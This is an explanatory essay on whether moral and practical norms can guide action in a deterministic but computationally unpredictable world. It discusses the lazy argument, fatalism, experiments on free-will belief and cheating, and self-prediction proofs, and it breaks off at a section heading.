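# Do norms still guide action if everything is determined but nobody can compute it?

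## What is the argument that norms still guide action in a determined world?

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the distant past already fixes both next century's weather and how a juror will vote tomorrow. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what this would mean for free will and blame. A narrower question is what it would mean for norms, the moral or practical rules and standards that people use to decide what they ought to do, such as "keep your promises" or "don't drive when you are tired". If the past has already fixed whether a tired driver will pull over, it is unclear what purpose the rule against driving tired serves.

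One answer is that norms remain useful because nobody inside the world knows in advance what she will choose, and the process of choosing helps determine what she chooses. Each step of this argument is easy to accept on its own, but how much the steps prove together depends on what "guide" means.

### Determinism without prediction

Philosophers usually define determinism in terms of entailment. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), a complete description of the world at any time, plus a complete specification of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended free will in a deterministic world in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), preferred a shorter definition, that "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future". Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability*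 (2006) examines this definition closely.

Neither definition mentions what anybody knows. Predictability, the thesis that what will happen can be known in advance, is therefore a separate matter, and the two come apart in both directions. A world with some chance in its laws could still have parts that run like clockwork, and a deterministic world could defeat every forecaster in it. (Fatalism is different again: it is the thesis that an outcome would come about whatever the agent chose or did.)

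The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace is largely responsible for the habit of conflating determinism with predictability. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. An agent who has to make a decision is poorly placed to predict the future in this way.

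Suppose a nurse wants to calculate from physics what she will do a month from now. If nothing travels faster than light, her action depends on the state of everything within a sphere one light-month in radius, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out. Information from the edge of that sphere takes a month to reach her, so she will have acted by the time she has all the data. Errors in the data would also grow. On an ideal frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, two shots that start almost exactly alike diverge widely after a few bounces off the obstacle, although strict laws govern both. The nurse's calculating would also be an event in the world whose future she is calculating, whereas Laplace's intellect seems to observe the world from outside. *Causal Determinism* concludes from the mathematics of the last two centuries that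 no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict the actual future.

Physics has not settled whether determinism is true. Many physicists think quantum mechanics refuted it, but Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory in which particles follow definite paths, puts that in doubt. Even Newton's mechanics, which inspired Laplace, may not be deterministic. The philosopher of physics John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped dome. By Norton's reading of Newton's laws, the ball may stay there for ever or start to slide at any moment and in any direction. The argument about norms therefore concerns what would follow if determinism were true. It would still matter if determinism were only nearly true. If a stray particle appeared once every thousand years somewhere in a vast region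 of space, determinism would be false, but that would not reassure anyone who worried about her choices.

Compatibilism is the view that agents can have free will in a deterministic world. A compatibilist need not think determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism rules out free will, and hard determinists are incompatibilists who think determinism is true.

### The argument in five steps

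Philosophers call a norm action-guiding if an agent can use it to decide what to do, given the knowledge and time she has. For example, "Report a dosing error as soon as you find it" is action-guiding for a nurse. "Do whatever will have the best consequences over the next two hundred years" is not action-guiding as it stands, because nobody can tell which act that is.

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws fix what an agent will do, but she does not learn from this what it is.
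2. She cannot compute it before she has to decide.
3. Her deciding is among the causes of what happens.
4. A norm that she can apply affects how she decides.
5. So norms can guide her, even if determinism is true.

Suppose the nurse finds, at the end of a shift, that she wrote down the wrong dose for a patient. She can report it or keep quiet. Step 1 is little more than the definition of determinism: knowing only that something fixes her choice, she can't infer which choice it fixes. Step 2 is the stronger claim that she can't derive her choice from the state of the world and the laws in the minute before she makes it. She may still predict, with fair confidence, that she will report the error, because she always has. We don't need to settle the harder question of whether logic also limits what she can predict about herself at this point in the argument.

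Step 3 meets the most resistance. *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* collects statements of the worry behind this resistance, including the claim that under determinism a chain of earlier causes ultimately compels every choice. If the early universe already determined what the nurse would do, the nurse's decision seems to play no part in causing it.

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, reply by separating two things people mean when they say one event caused another. When Betty trips Arthur and he falls, the trip is *sufficient* for the fall if he falls in every situation much like the actual one in which she trips him. It is *necessary* if she trips him in every such situation in which he falls. Determinism concerns only sufficiency. The exact state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, but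 it was not necessary, since he could have died the same way in a universe that began with a few particles elsewhere. The fact that Oswald pulled a trigger explains more about why Kennedy died than that early state does.

A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post that summarises the paper, objected that Oswald's shot was not strictly necessary either, because somebody else might have killed Kennedy. The blogger agreed, and added that what counts as necessary depends on which situations one compares. This does not undermine Step 3, which requires only an ordinary dependence: in situations much like the nurse's, she files a report if she decides to and files none if she decides against it. That dependence holds whether or not something earlier caused her decision.

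In a determined world, the nurse's decision helps produce the one possible future rather than changing it to a different one. Dennett gives the example of a person who sees a baseball coming and ducks. In Dennett's view, the ball was never really going to hit him, because the sight of it set off the reaction that moved his head. Ducking produced the only future there was ever going to be. Steward replies that if only one future is physically possible, the actual course of events is still inevitable in a perfectly intelligible sense. That seems right, and it is consistent with the five steps, which concern how the one future comes about.

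Step 4 is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, since people forget rules or bend them to fit what they already wanted. It is true of the nurse only if her decisions depend on the hospital's rule in the same sense as before, meaning that without the rule she would, at least sometimes, have decided differently. Few people would deny that some norms affect some agents in this way.

### A chess program

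Dennett's favourite illustration is a chess-playing computer, which appears in the section "A Computer Chess Marathon" of *Freedom Evolves* and in his joint work with Christopher Taylor. A chess program may use "random" numbers to vary its play, but an ordinary computer generates these by a fixed procedure. Dennett and Taylor note, in a passage quoted in the Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, that if you switched the machine off and ran the same program again from a cold start, it would play exactly the same varied series of games.

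But the program has to work out each move. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described such a process in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). One part of the system computes the available actions and their consequences, and another picks the action whose consequences the system prefers. In chess, the first part searches through moves, replies and replies to replies. The second uses an evaluation rule, a formula that scores every position.

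To see what the evaluation rule does, suppose a chess program looks two moves ahead and scores each position as *m* + *ws*, where *m* is its lead in pieces (a pawn counts 1), *s* measures its king's safety, and *w* is the weight the programmer gives safety. The program can either castle or capture a pawn, and its opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | *m* | *s* | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
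|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Capture | B | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Castle | C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Castle | D | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The program assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it compares the lowest score under each move. That score is 1 − 2*w* for capturing and *w* for castling. When *w* is 0.1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, so the program captures. When *w* is 0.5, they are 0 and 0.5, so it castles. The choice switches when *w* is one third, where the two scores are equal.

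With either weight, the code and the position determine the move before the search begins. But no line of the code contains the move, so the program has to find it by searching, and a different evaluation rule leads to a different move from the same position. The program fits the pattern of steps 3 and 4, even though nobody thinks it has hidden freedom.

McCarthy contrasts programs that search for a move with Ken Thompson's chess endgame programs, which look up the move in a stored table when five or fewer pieces remain. A lookup program may play exactly like one that searches, but it compares nothing when it moves, and it has no weight to adjust. People also act this way when long practice has replaced comparison with reflex. A norm can still affect them by shaping their training, but they don't consult it when they act.

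The Information Philosopher page objects that a chess computer fed with true quantum randomness would not repeat its games. That is correct, but it does not change the role of the weight. If a second, faster machine runs the same code on the same position and prints the move in advance, anyone who reads the printout knows the move, but the evaluation rule in the first machine is as effective as before. The rule's influence therefore does not come from ignorance of the move, whatever else ignorance contributes to the argument.

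### What "guide" could mean

Step 5 can be read as any of three conclusions, the weakest of which is that norms influence behaviour. This follows from steps 3 and 4 alone, and the chess program is a good model of it. But it establishes little, because threats, advertising jingles and a gambler's rule never to bet on thirteen also influence behaviour.

A norm can affect what an agent does without being *rational* to use. The gambler's rule affects every bet, but there is no good reason to follow it. If the nurse already knew for certain that she would report the error, there would seem to be little left for her to decide. Because she does not know, she still has a decision to make, and it is sensible to use a rule that has served patients well. This is sensible largely because of the rule's good record, since her ignorance gives her an occasion to think but does not show that this rule is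 better than another.

Fischer (2003), reviewing *Freedom Evolves*, raises a deeper difficulty. Fischer agrees with Dennett that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism, and grants that people who do not know the details of the past can sensibly use a loose notion of what is possible. But Fischer argues that a deliberating agent pictures paths that branch off from the actual past under the actual laws, and that a benefit on one of those paths bears on her reasoning only if she can "get there from here". Suppose the nurse will in fact keep quiet. Under determinism, no path leads from her actual past, under the actual laws, to a report, so on Fischer's picture the good that a report would do is no reason for her to make one. A defender of the argument has to show either that a path counts as open when the agent cannot tell that it is closed, or that Fischer's picture is too demanding,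 and the five steps show neither.

The last conclusion is that the "ought" statements are *true*, so the nurse really ought to report the error. Steps 1 to 4 describe what she knows and what causes what, and on most views descriptions alone don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Someone who thinks morality is a useful fiction could accept all four steps without accepting this conclusion, and so could a hard determinist. The principle that "ought" implies "can" gives another reason for doubt. On this principle, an agent is obliged to do something only if she is able to do it. If determinism means that a nurse who keeps quiet was never able to report the error, then it was false that she ought to have reported it, however much good the rule does in the hospital.

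## If the future is fixed, is there any point in trying?

Apart from whether she was able to report the error, the nurse may wonder more simply why she should bother to report it if the past has already settled whether the wrong dose will harm her patient. Ancient Greek philosophers called this reasoning the lazy argument, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing.

### The sick person and the doctor

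The earliest surviving full version comes from the Roman statesman Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC). The Christian theologian Origen gave much the same version in the third century AD. Both concern a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor.

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
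3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well if we replace "fated" with "true from all eternity". A modern determinist could instead say that the past and the laws of nature entail that you will recover.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer to this argument. Cicero reports that he distinguished simple facts from compound ones. "Socrates will die on this day" is simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will father Oedipus" is compound, because it depends on Laius sleeping with a woman. Likewise, Milo can't wrestle at the Olympic games without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", or fated together. Recovering and calling the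 doctor may be fated together too, in which case the first premise is false.

Chrysippus's reply is right, but the examples make it look easier to apply than it is. A contest without an opponent is impossible by definition, whereas people often recover without a doctor. To know whether recovery depends on calling the doctor in a particular case, we have to know something about the illness and what doctors can do for it. The reply therefore shows that the lazy argument fails as a general argument, because its first premise can be false, but it doesn't show that any particular effort is worthwhile.

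Carneades, a sceptical philosopher of the following century, was not satisfied with it. In Cicero's account, he argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then necessity governs everything and nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This is a different complaint, because a patient who accepted it but still believed in fate would conclude that calling the doctor was not up to her, but would have no reason to think the doctor useless.

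Historians of philosophy still disagree about how well the Stoics fared in this dispute. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that many objections from Alexander, an ancient follower of Aristotle, miss their target, but argues that his version of the lazy argument does not.

### What would happen otherwise

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *From Determinism to Resignation; and How to Stop It* (2013), treats fatalism as a claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Philosophers call statements of this kind counterfactuals. A fatalist about the patient's recovery accepts this pair:

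- If she called a doctor, she would recover.
- If she did not call a doctor, she would recover.

A determinist can reject the second statement and accept this pair instead:

- If she called a doctor, she would recover.
- If she did not call a doctor, she would not recover.

Determinism implies that the past and the laws of nature fix both whether a patient calls a doctor and whether she recovers, but not that she would recover either way. The lazy argument, which concludes that calling is pointless, seems plausible because "whether or not" is ambiguous. If she will in fact recover, adding "whether or not she calls" may seem harmless. But the conclusion needs the stronger, counterfactual reading, that she would recover even if she didn't call, and nothing about fate or eternal truth supports that.

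Sometimes the fatalist's pair is true. Consider four patients in a deterministic world:

| Patient's situation | If she called a doctor | If she did not call | Would calling help her recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common cold | She would recover | She would recover | No |
| Bacterial meningitis, caught early | She would recover | She would die | Yes |
| An untreatable disease | She would die | She would die | No |
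| A mild fever, and a doctor who drains too much blood | She would die | She would recover | No, it would kill her |

Determinism is true in all four cases, so we can't use it to decide which patients should call. The lazy argument wrongly treats every patient as if she were in the first or third row. A real patient often doesn't know which row she is in, which is a good reason to call.

The mistake is also easy to see in numbers. Suppose recovery is worth 100 to the patient and the doctor charges 5. As far as she can tell, her chance of recovering is 0.9 if she calls the doctor and 0.3 if she doesn't. The lazy argument considers the two possible fates separately. If she is fated to recover, she ends up with 95 if she calls and 100 if she doesn't. If she is fated not to recover, she ends up with −5 if she calls and 0 if she doesn't. Either way, she seems to do better by 5 if she doesn't call.

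Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, which means choosing an option because it is better in every case. It is only reliable if the choice doesn't affect which case she is in, and here it does. The expected value of calling is 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, and the expected value of not calling is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 describe her uncertainty, so she can use them even if determinism is true.

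Holton thinks the argument that we should resign ourselves because the future is predictable is more of a threat than the parallel argument from determinism, but that there are strong grounds for denying that the future is predictable.

### Is a consistent determinist a fatalist?

The American philosopher Richard Taylor (not Dennett's co-author Christopher Taylor) thought that a consistent determinist must be a fatalist about everything. If fatalism means that the outcome would be the same whatever the agent did, the patient with meningitis is a counterexample. The past determines that she calls for help and survives, but she would have died if she hadn't called.

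Taylor, however, used "fatalism" for the belief that whatever happens is unavoidable. The claim is harder to dismiss in that sense. Suppose the patient does not call, and dies. Under determinism, her death followed from the distant past and the laws of nature, and she had no control over either. An incompatibilist will say she could not have avoided it. A compatibilist will say she could have, because the phone was beside the bed and she would have lived if she had decided to call. Determinism leads to Taylor's kind of fatalism only if the incompatibilist is right about what people are able to do.

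Even then, the lazy conclusion doesn't follow. If the patient was unable to call, it may be false that she ought to have called, and Fischer would add that a benefit she had no way of reaching gave her no reason to act. But a call would still have saved her, whereas the lazy argument is supposed to prove that calling would have made no difference.

In 1962 Taylor also published an argument for fatalism that does not assume determinism. A naval commander is about to give one of two orders. The first would ensure a sea battle tomorrow, and the second would ensure that there is none. Suppose it is true now that there will be a battle. The second order can't occur without a peaceful day tomorrow, so a peaceful day is a necessary condition of giving it, and that condition is missing. Taylor assumed that nobody can perform an act if a condition necessary for it is missing at any time, including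 later. So the commander can't give the second order. If it is true now that there won't be a battle, the same reasoning rules out the first order, so in either case there is one order the commander can't give.

The assumption about necessary conditions is the weak point, because it treats the consequences of an act as requirements for it. Suppose that flipping a switch is enough to light a lamp. If the lamp stays dark all evening, we can infer that nobody flipped the switch, but the darkness didn't stop anyone from flipping it. In the same way, tomorrow's battle may be evidence of which order the commander gave, but it doesn't prevent the commander from giving the other one.

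Taylor's example also depends on the orders making a difference, since one leads to battle and the other to peace. A commander convinced by the argument would still have just as much reason to care which order to give. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that the idle argument never attracted as much critical interest as Taylor's, although it has lasted far longer. It may have lasted partly because people confuse the two arguments, and move from "I couldn't have done otherwise" to "it wouldn't have mattered if I had".

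### Thinking that makes no difference

Someone who accepts all this could still apply the lazy argument to deliberation. If I am fated to call the doctor, she might think, then I will call whether or not I think it over, so I needn't think. The same reply applies here. She ordinarily calls because she decides to, and she decides to because she has thought about her symptoms. Thinking would be pointless only if she would call whatever she concluded.

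The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray call this last possibility "bypassing", meaning that the causes of an action do not work through the agent's beliefs, wishes and decisions. A person who thought her own mind worked this way would not believe that she would do whichever option she judged best because she judged it best. Philosophers call this belief deliberative efficacy. Determinism does not imply bypassing, since the chess program's move is fixed in advance but still depends on the program's search.

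Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, argue that many people mistake determinism for the claim that their decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they do. Participants read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, then judged whether people there could be free and responsible and whether their mental states affected what they did. Participants who denied that people there were responsible also tended to say that mental states had no effect. Nahmias and Murray conclude that much of the apparent public support for incompatibilism comes from this mistake.

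Other researchers think the participants mean what they say. The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) discusses a person who craves ice cream but resists buying any. People seem to judge that nobody in a deterministic universe could do this. The blog takes this as a sign of an extreme incompatibilism, on which determinism rules out even ordinary self-control as well as moral responsibility. On this reading, researchers should try to find out why people see human agency this way, rather than keep adjusting their questions until people give more respectable answers.

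It's hard to tell these explanations apart with questionnaires, partly because many participants have trouble understanding determinism. For the argument about norms, it doesn't matter much which is right. If people are confused, they need a better explanation, but if they sincerely believe that a determined person can't resist ice cream, they have to argue for it, because a person whose wish to save money outweighs her craving seems no harder to fit into a deterministic world than one who gives in.

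### Cheating after reading about determinism

If people tend to think that determinism means their decisions make no difference, learning that it is true might lead them to give up on norms. *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) was the first paper to test for this effect experimentally.

In their first experiment, 30 undergraduates read a passage from a book by the scientist Francis Crick. Half read that free will is an illusion, and the others read a passage about consciousness that didn't mention free will. They then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that a fault in the computer would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that they should press it and work honestly. Those who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, and the others 9.7 times.

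As Vohs and Schooler pointed out, a participant could "cheat" on this task by doing nothing, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. The lazy argument would lead us to expect passivity, but students who stop bothering to press a space bar have not necessarily given up on morality. In the second experiment, participants could cheat only by taking action. Vohs and Schooler assigned 122 undergraduates to five groups. Some groups spent a minute on each of 15 statements, which for one group favoured determinism (for example, that we are ultimately "biological computers"). Participants in three of the groups then marked their own answers to 15 test questions, shredded the answer sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. The determinism group took more money than the others.

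The evidence from this second experiment is weaker than it first appeared. The researchers knew only how many coins each small batch of participants had taken, so one or two heavy cheaters could have raised a whole batch's average. The published analysis treated the 119 usable participants as separate data points and found a difference among the five groups with a *p*-value below 0.01. (A *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.) In Vohs and Schooler's corrected statistics, which use 72 data points, the *p*-value is 0.068, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The narrower comparison of the determinism group with the other four still has a *p*-value of 0.01.

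Later attempts to reproduce these results mostly failed. A project that repeated 100 psychology experiments included the first of these two and found no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5* then checked whether that failure was due to a difficult text or a poor questionnaire. Its 621 participants used either the earlier materials or a version with an easier text and a more reliable measure of belief. Neither version changed cheating or belief in free will.

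Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), ran five studies with 162, 283, 268, 804 and 982 participants, and registered their plans for four of them in advance. Two tested only whether the original statements changed belief. The other three also gave participants a chance to cheat online. The researchers describe their efforts as "largely unsuccessful". They found it hard to shift people's beliefs reliably, and the link with cheating was inconsistent.

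*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough summary. It combines 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, who ran the original experiments with Vohs, is a co-author. The table gives each effect's size in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals typically differ from one another, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated the figures for the two original experiments.

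| Source | Sample | Effect on belief in free will | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first experiment | 30 people | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Vohs and Schooler, second experiment | 122 people | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| *Many Labs 5* | 621 people | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.22) | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.22) |
| Genschow and colleagues | 119 experiments on belief, 8 on cheating | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.39 (−0.12 to 0.91) |

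An effect of 0.29 is small. The average person who read the material against free will had a weaker belief in free will than about 61% of the comparison group. The estimate of 0.39 for cheating is larger but very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the original work. The average effect on cheating was 0.94 among experiments confirmed to have changed people's beliefs and 0.02 among the rest, but three of the four results behind the 0.94 came from Vohs and Schooler.

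Genschow and colleagues also pooled 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour in general, including aggression and refusing to help. They found an average effect of 0.33, but small experiments tended to report large effects and large ones none. This is what we would expect if small experiments that find nothing go unpublished. When they corrected for this statistically, the estimate fell to zero. The correction is less reliable for cheating alone, because there are so few experiments. Overall, they found no good evidence that these texts change behaviour, but they could not rule it out.

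Later research has not restored support for the original claim. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public record of replications. FORRT's *Determined to conform* lists a failed attempt by Smith in 2025 to replicate the finding that disbelief in free will makes people conform more. FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* lists a successful replication from 2024, but of a finding about how people explain what others do. A few newer experiments report effects on conduct, such as less willingness to step in when imagining an emergency, with *p*-values not far below 0.05.

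Even the effect on belief may be weaker than it appears. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) tested whether the change lasts. Its third experiment kept participants from connecting the questionnaire about free will with the earlier session in which they had read the text, and the lasting effect disappeared. Some participants in the earlier experiments may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

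Researchers have also compared people who already differ in their beliefs, which avoids having to change someone's world view in ten minutes. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* covers four such studies. People who cared more about being moral were more generous (a correlation of 0.17) and cheated less, so the tests could detect differences in character. But believers in free will did not seem to be nicer than other people. *Free to be Healthy?*, however, found that believers tend to have healthier habits, which is close to Cicero's example. Belief in free will may encourage people to look after themselves, or people who manage to do so may find it easier to believe that they are in control.

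### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments isolates belief in determinism. The texts say that free will is an illusion, which a compatibilist who accepts determinism would deny. Genschow and colleagues found that such texts also slightly increase belief in fate, by 0.13 standard deviations, and weaken belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by 0.29. A replication of earlier work is titled *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*, so belief in dualism may matter more than belief in free will or fate. If the texts did make people behave worse, we wouldn't know which of these changes was responsible. A fairer test would teach people the difference between determinism and fatalism, check that they had understood it, and then follow their behaviour for months.

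But even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what people do when they believe in determinism. If determinists skipped their medicine, that would be a good reason to explain determinism more carefully to patients, but it wouldn't make skipping medicine sensible, any more than a gambler's habit of betting on black after five reds makes black more likely. If determinists took their medicine like everyone else, they might just be ignoring what their view implies. Whether a patient has reason to take her medicine depends on whether she would be worse off without it, which we could learn only by testing the medicine.

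## Can an agent predict her own decision?

A patient who is unsure whether she will recover has a good reason to call a doctor, but it is less clear that she has one if she already knows how her illness will end. Holton's argument from predictability starts from this doubt. If the argument works, trying to bring about an outcome is pointless whenever that outcome can be known in advance.

### From what is known to what could be known

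Holton's argument begins with a patient who knows that she will recover. She seems to have no reason to pay a doctor for something she is already sure of. The argument then moves by small steps to a patient who has no such knowledge. We can lay the steps out like this:

1. The patient knows that she will recover, so calling a doctor is pointless.
2. The patient doesn't know, but her sister knows whether she will recover. If the sister knows that she will, calling is pointless. If the sister knows that she won't, calling is pointless too.
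3. Nobody knows yet, but a correct prediction is lying in an envelope that anybody could open.
4. Nobody has written a prediction, but somebody could work one out from the evidence.

Each step looks too small to matter. It would be odd if calling became worthwhile just because the sister left an envelope unopened. And if predictability is true, every patient is in the fourth position, and so is anyone else trying to achieve something.

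One possible objection is to the first step, because much depends on how the patient knows she will recover. If a blood test has shown that she is over the infection, she will recover without the doctor, and calling is pointless. But her only grounds for expecting to recover may be her knowledge that she is about to call and that the doctor has an effective drug. In that case she can't sensibly reason "I will recover, so I needn't call", because if she doesn't call, she loses those grounds.

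We could also object to the second step. Suppose the patient is more likely to recover if she calls. If her sister is always right, the sister is also more likely to expect a recovery if the patient calls. What the sister knows therefore varies with what the patient does. Considering the sister's two possible beliefs separately repeats the mistake in the lazy argument.

Holton's own reply is to deny that everything that will happen can be known in advance.

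### The contrary lamp

Holton's example is a lamp wired to do the opposite of any prediction shown to it. Suppose that someone holds up a card reading "on" or "off" in front of the lamp's sensor just before noon, and that the circuit sets the lamp at noon. There are only four ways in which such a circuit could respond:

| Circuit | Card reads "on" | Card reads "off" | Which card is correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
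| Always on | Lamp on | Lamp on | "On" |
| Always off | Lamp off | Lamp off | "Off" |
| Obedient | Lamp on | Lamp off | Either |
| Contrary | Lamp off | Lamp on | Neither |

All four circuits are deterministic, and the contrary one has simple wiring. But nobody can show it a correct prediction of what it will do, and more data or a better computer wouldn't help.

The lamp is still predictable to anyone who doesn't show it the prediction. If I know that you will hold up the "on" card, I can be sure that the lamp will be off. But an agent who predicts her own decision can't hide the prediction from herself. If she is set on doing the opposite of whatever she predicts, she can't predict her decision correctly and still have the prediction in mind when she acts.

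The example depends on there being only two options. A dimmer lamp might respond to a predicted brightness *p*, between 0 and 1, by setting its brightness to 1 − *p*. This lamp is also contrary, but a prediction of 0.5 comes true. Any lamp whose brightness varies continuously with the prediction has at least one correct prediction. Decisions such as whether to call a doctor are more like the switch than the dimmer.

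Holton's lamp is a counterexample to the claim that everyone, including the people being predicted, can know everything in advance. It helps the patient less, because someone who wants to get well has no motive to behave like the contrary lamp. When it comes to calling a doctor, most seriously ill people are more like the circuit that is always on. If the patient's recovery is predictable, she needs one of the earlier replies, which work even if she has seen a correct prediction.

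### Predictors and avoiders

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that keeping the prediction secret does not help either. He imagined a person, whom we can call the avoider, whose strongest wish is to do what a certain predictor does not expect. If the avoider has the same data, laws of nature and computing power as the predictor, the avoider can repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the prediction and do the opposite.

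David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument assumes both people have time to finish. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's calculations, so the more the avoider calculates, the more time the predictor needs, and vice versa. For any avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and for any predictor such an avoider, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough time when paired with each other.

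To see why, suppose that reproducing someone's calculation takes one step more than the calculation itself. If the predictor has time for *p* steps and the avoider for *a* steps, the predictor finishes only if *p* ≥ *a* + 1, and the avoider finishes only if *a* ≥ *p* + 1. These conditions can't both hold, since together they imply that *p* ≥ *p* + 2, so only the one with more time finishes. Scriven's argument therefore gives no reason to think that any human is unpredictable to every possible predictor.

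A person who tries to predict her own decision must divide her time between predicting and deciding. If she could predict the decision only by reproducing all the thinking that leads to it, she could never finish the prediction before she decided. But she may know a shortcut, so we need to ask whether shortcuts always exist.

### Lloyd's two proofs

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, models a decision maker, or "decider", as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite list of rules. Given a yes-or-no question, a decider answers yes, answers no or computes for ever. We can number all the deciders and all the questions, so we can give a decider its own number as a question.

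Lloyd's first result is that no program can work out, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. In computer science, a problem that no algorithm answers correctly in every case is called undecidable. The proof adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop:

1. Suppose that there is such a predictor, P. When we give it a decider and a question, it always returns "yes", "no" or "never decides", and it is always right.
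2. Build a new decider, D, that contains P. When D receives a number *k*, it uses P to find out how decider *k* responds to question *k*. If P returns "yes", D answers no. If P returns "no" or "never decides", D answers yes.
3. D follows a finite list of rules, so it has a number of its own, *n*. Give D the question *n*.
4. D now uses P to predict D. If P returns "yes", D answers no. If P returns "no" or "never decides", D answers yes. P is wrong in every case.
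5. So there is no such predictor.

D behaves like the contrary lamp, except that nobody has to show it the prediction, because it computes the prediction itself.

Real deciders can't think for ever. Lloyd's second proof gives them a deadline of *T* steps, where *T* depends on the length of the decider's description and of the question, and treats silence at the deadline as a no. (A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight.) The problem is now decidable, since we can run any decider for *T* steps and see what it does. But this takes at least as long as the decision, and Lloyd argues that no general method is always fast enough:

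1. Suppose that a predictor, F, always finds out within *T* steps what any decider will answer by its deadline.
2. Build a decider, G, that contains F. When G receives a number *k*, it uses F to predict how decider *k* responds to question *k*, and gives the opposite answer.
3. Since F meets the deadline, so does G.
4. Give G its own number. F predicts G's answer correctly, but G gives the opposite of what F predicts. This is a contradiction, so there is no such F.

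The third step ignores the short time G needs to copy the number *k* before it can run F. If copying makes G miss the deadline, that counts as a no, which might be what F predicted. Strictly, then, the proof rules out only a predictor that always finishes with a few steps to spare. Lloyd cites a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, by which a slower method can make the prediction in a number of steps proportional to *T*². For a deadline of a thousand steps, that is on the order of a million.

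### What remains predictable

Both proofs concern methods that must work for every decider and every question. A method for one particular decider can be much faster. Suppose a committee always debates for a month and then votes no. Anyone who has noticed the pattern, including the committee itself, can predict the next vote immediately.

Lloyd sometimes forgets this restriction. In the paper's summary, he claims that a time-limited decider takes longer to simulate her decision than to make it, as though this held for every decision. He proves only that any general method of prediction will sometimes take longer.

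The proofs also don't rule out predictions that are usually right. Lloyd mentions research on predictors that are allowed some mistakes. Each must fail some of the time, but better predictors can fail less and less often. The first proof also relies on unlimited memory, which no human has. A deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory, left to run by itself, must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An outside observer with enough memory could in principle always tell which.

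Other people may also find a decision easy to predict when the person making it does not. Lloyd and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years. Lloyd would spend a long time over the menu, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order because she remembered the previous lunches, so she didn't need to simulate his brain.

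The nurse who has always reported her errors is probably just as predictable, to her colleagues and to herself. Lloyd's proofs therefore don't establish the second step of the argument about norms if it means that she can't know what she will do. They establish that no method is guaranteed to tell her, in every case and ahead of time, what she will decide. This matters most when a case is new and difficult. If she has no similar decisions to go by, she may have no quicker way to find out what she will decide than to weigh the reasons and decide. (Whether she could still deliberate if she were already certain of the answer is a question about deliberation, which these proofs do not address.)

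### Computational irreducibility

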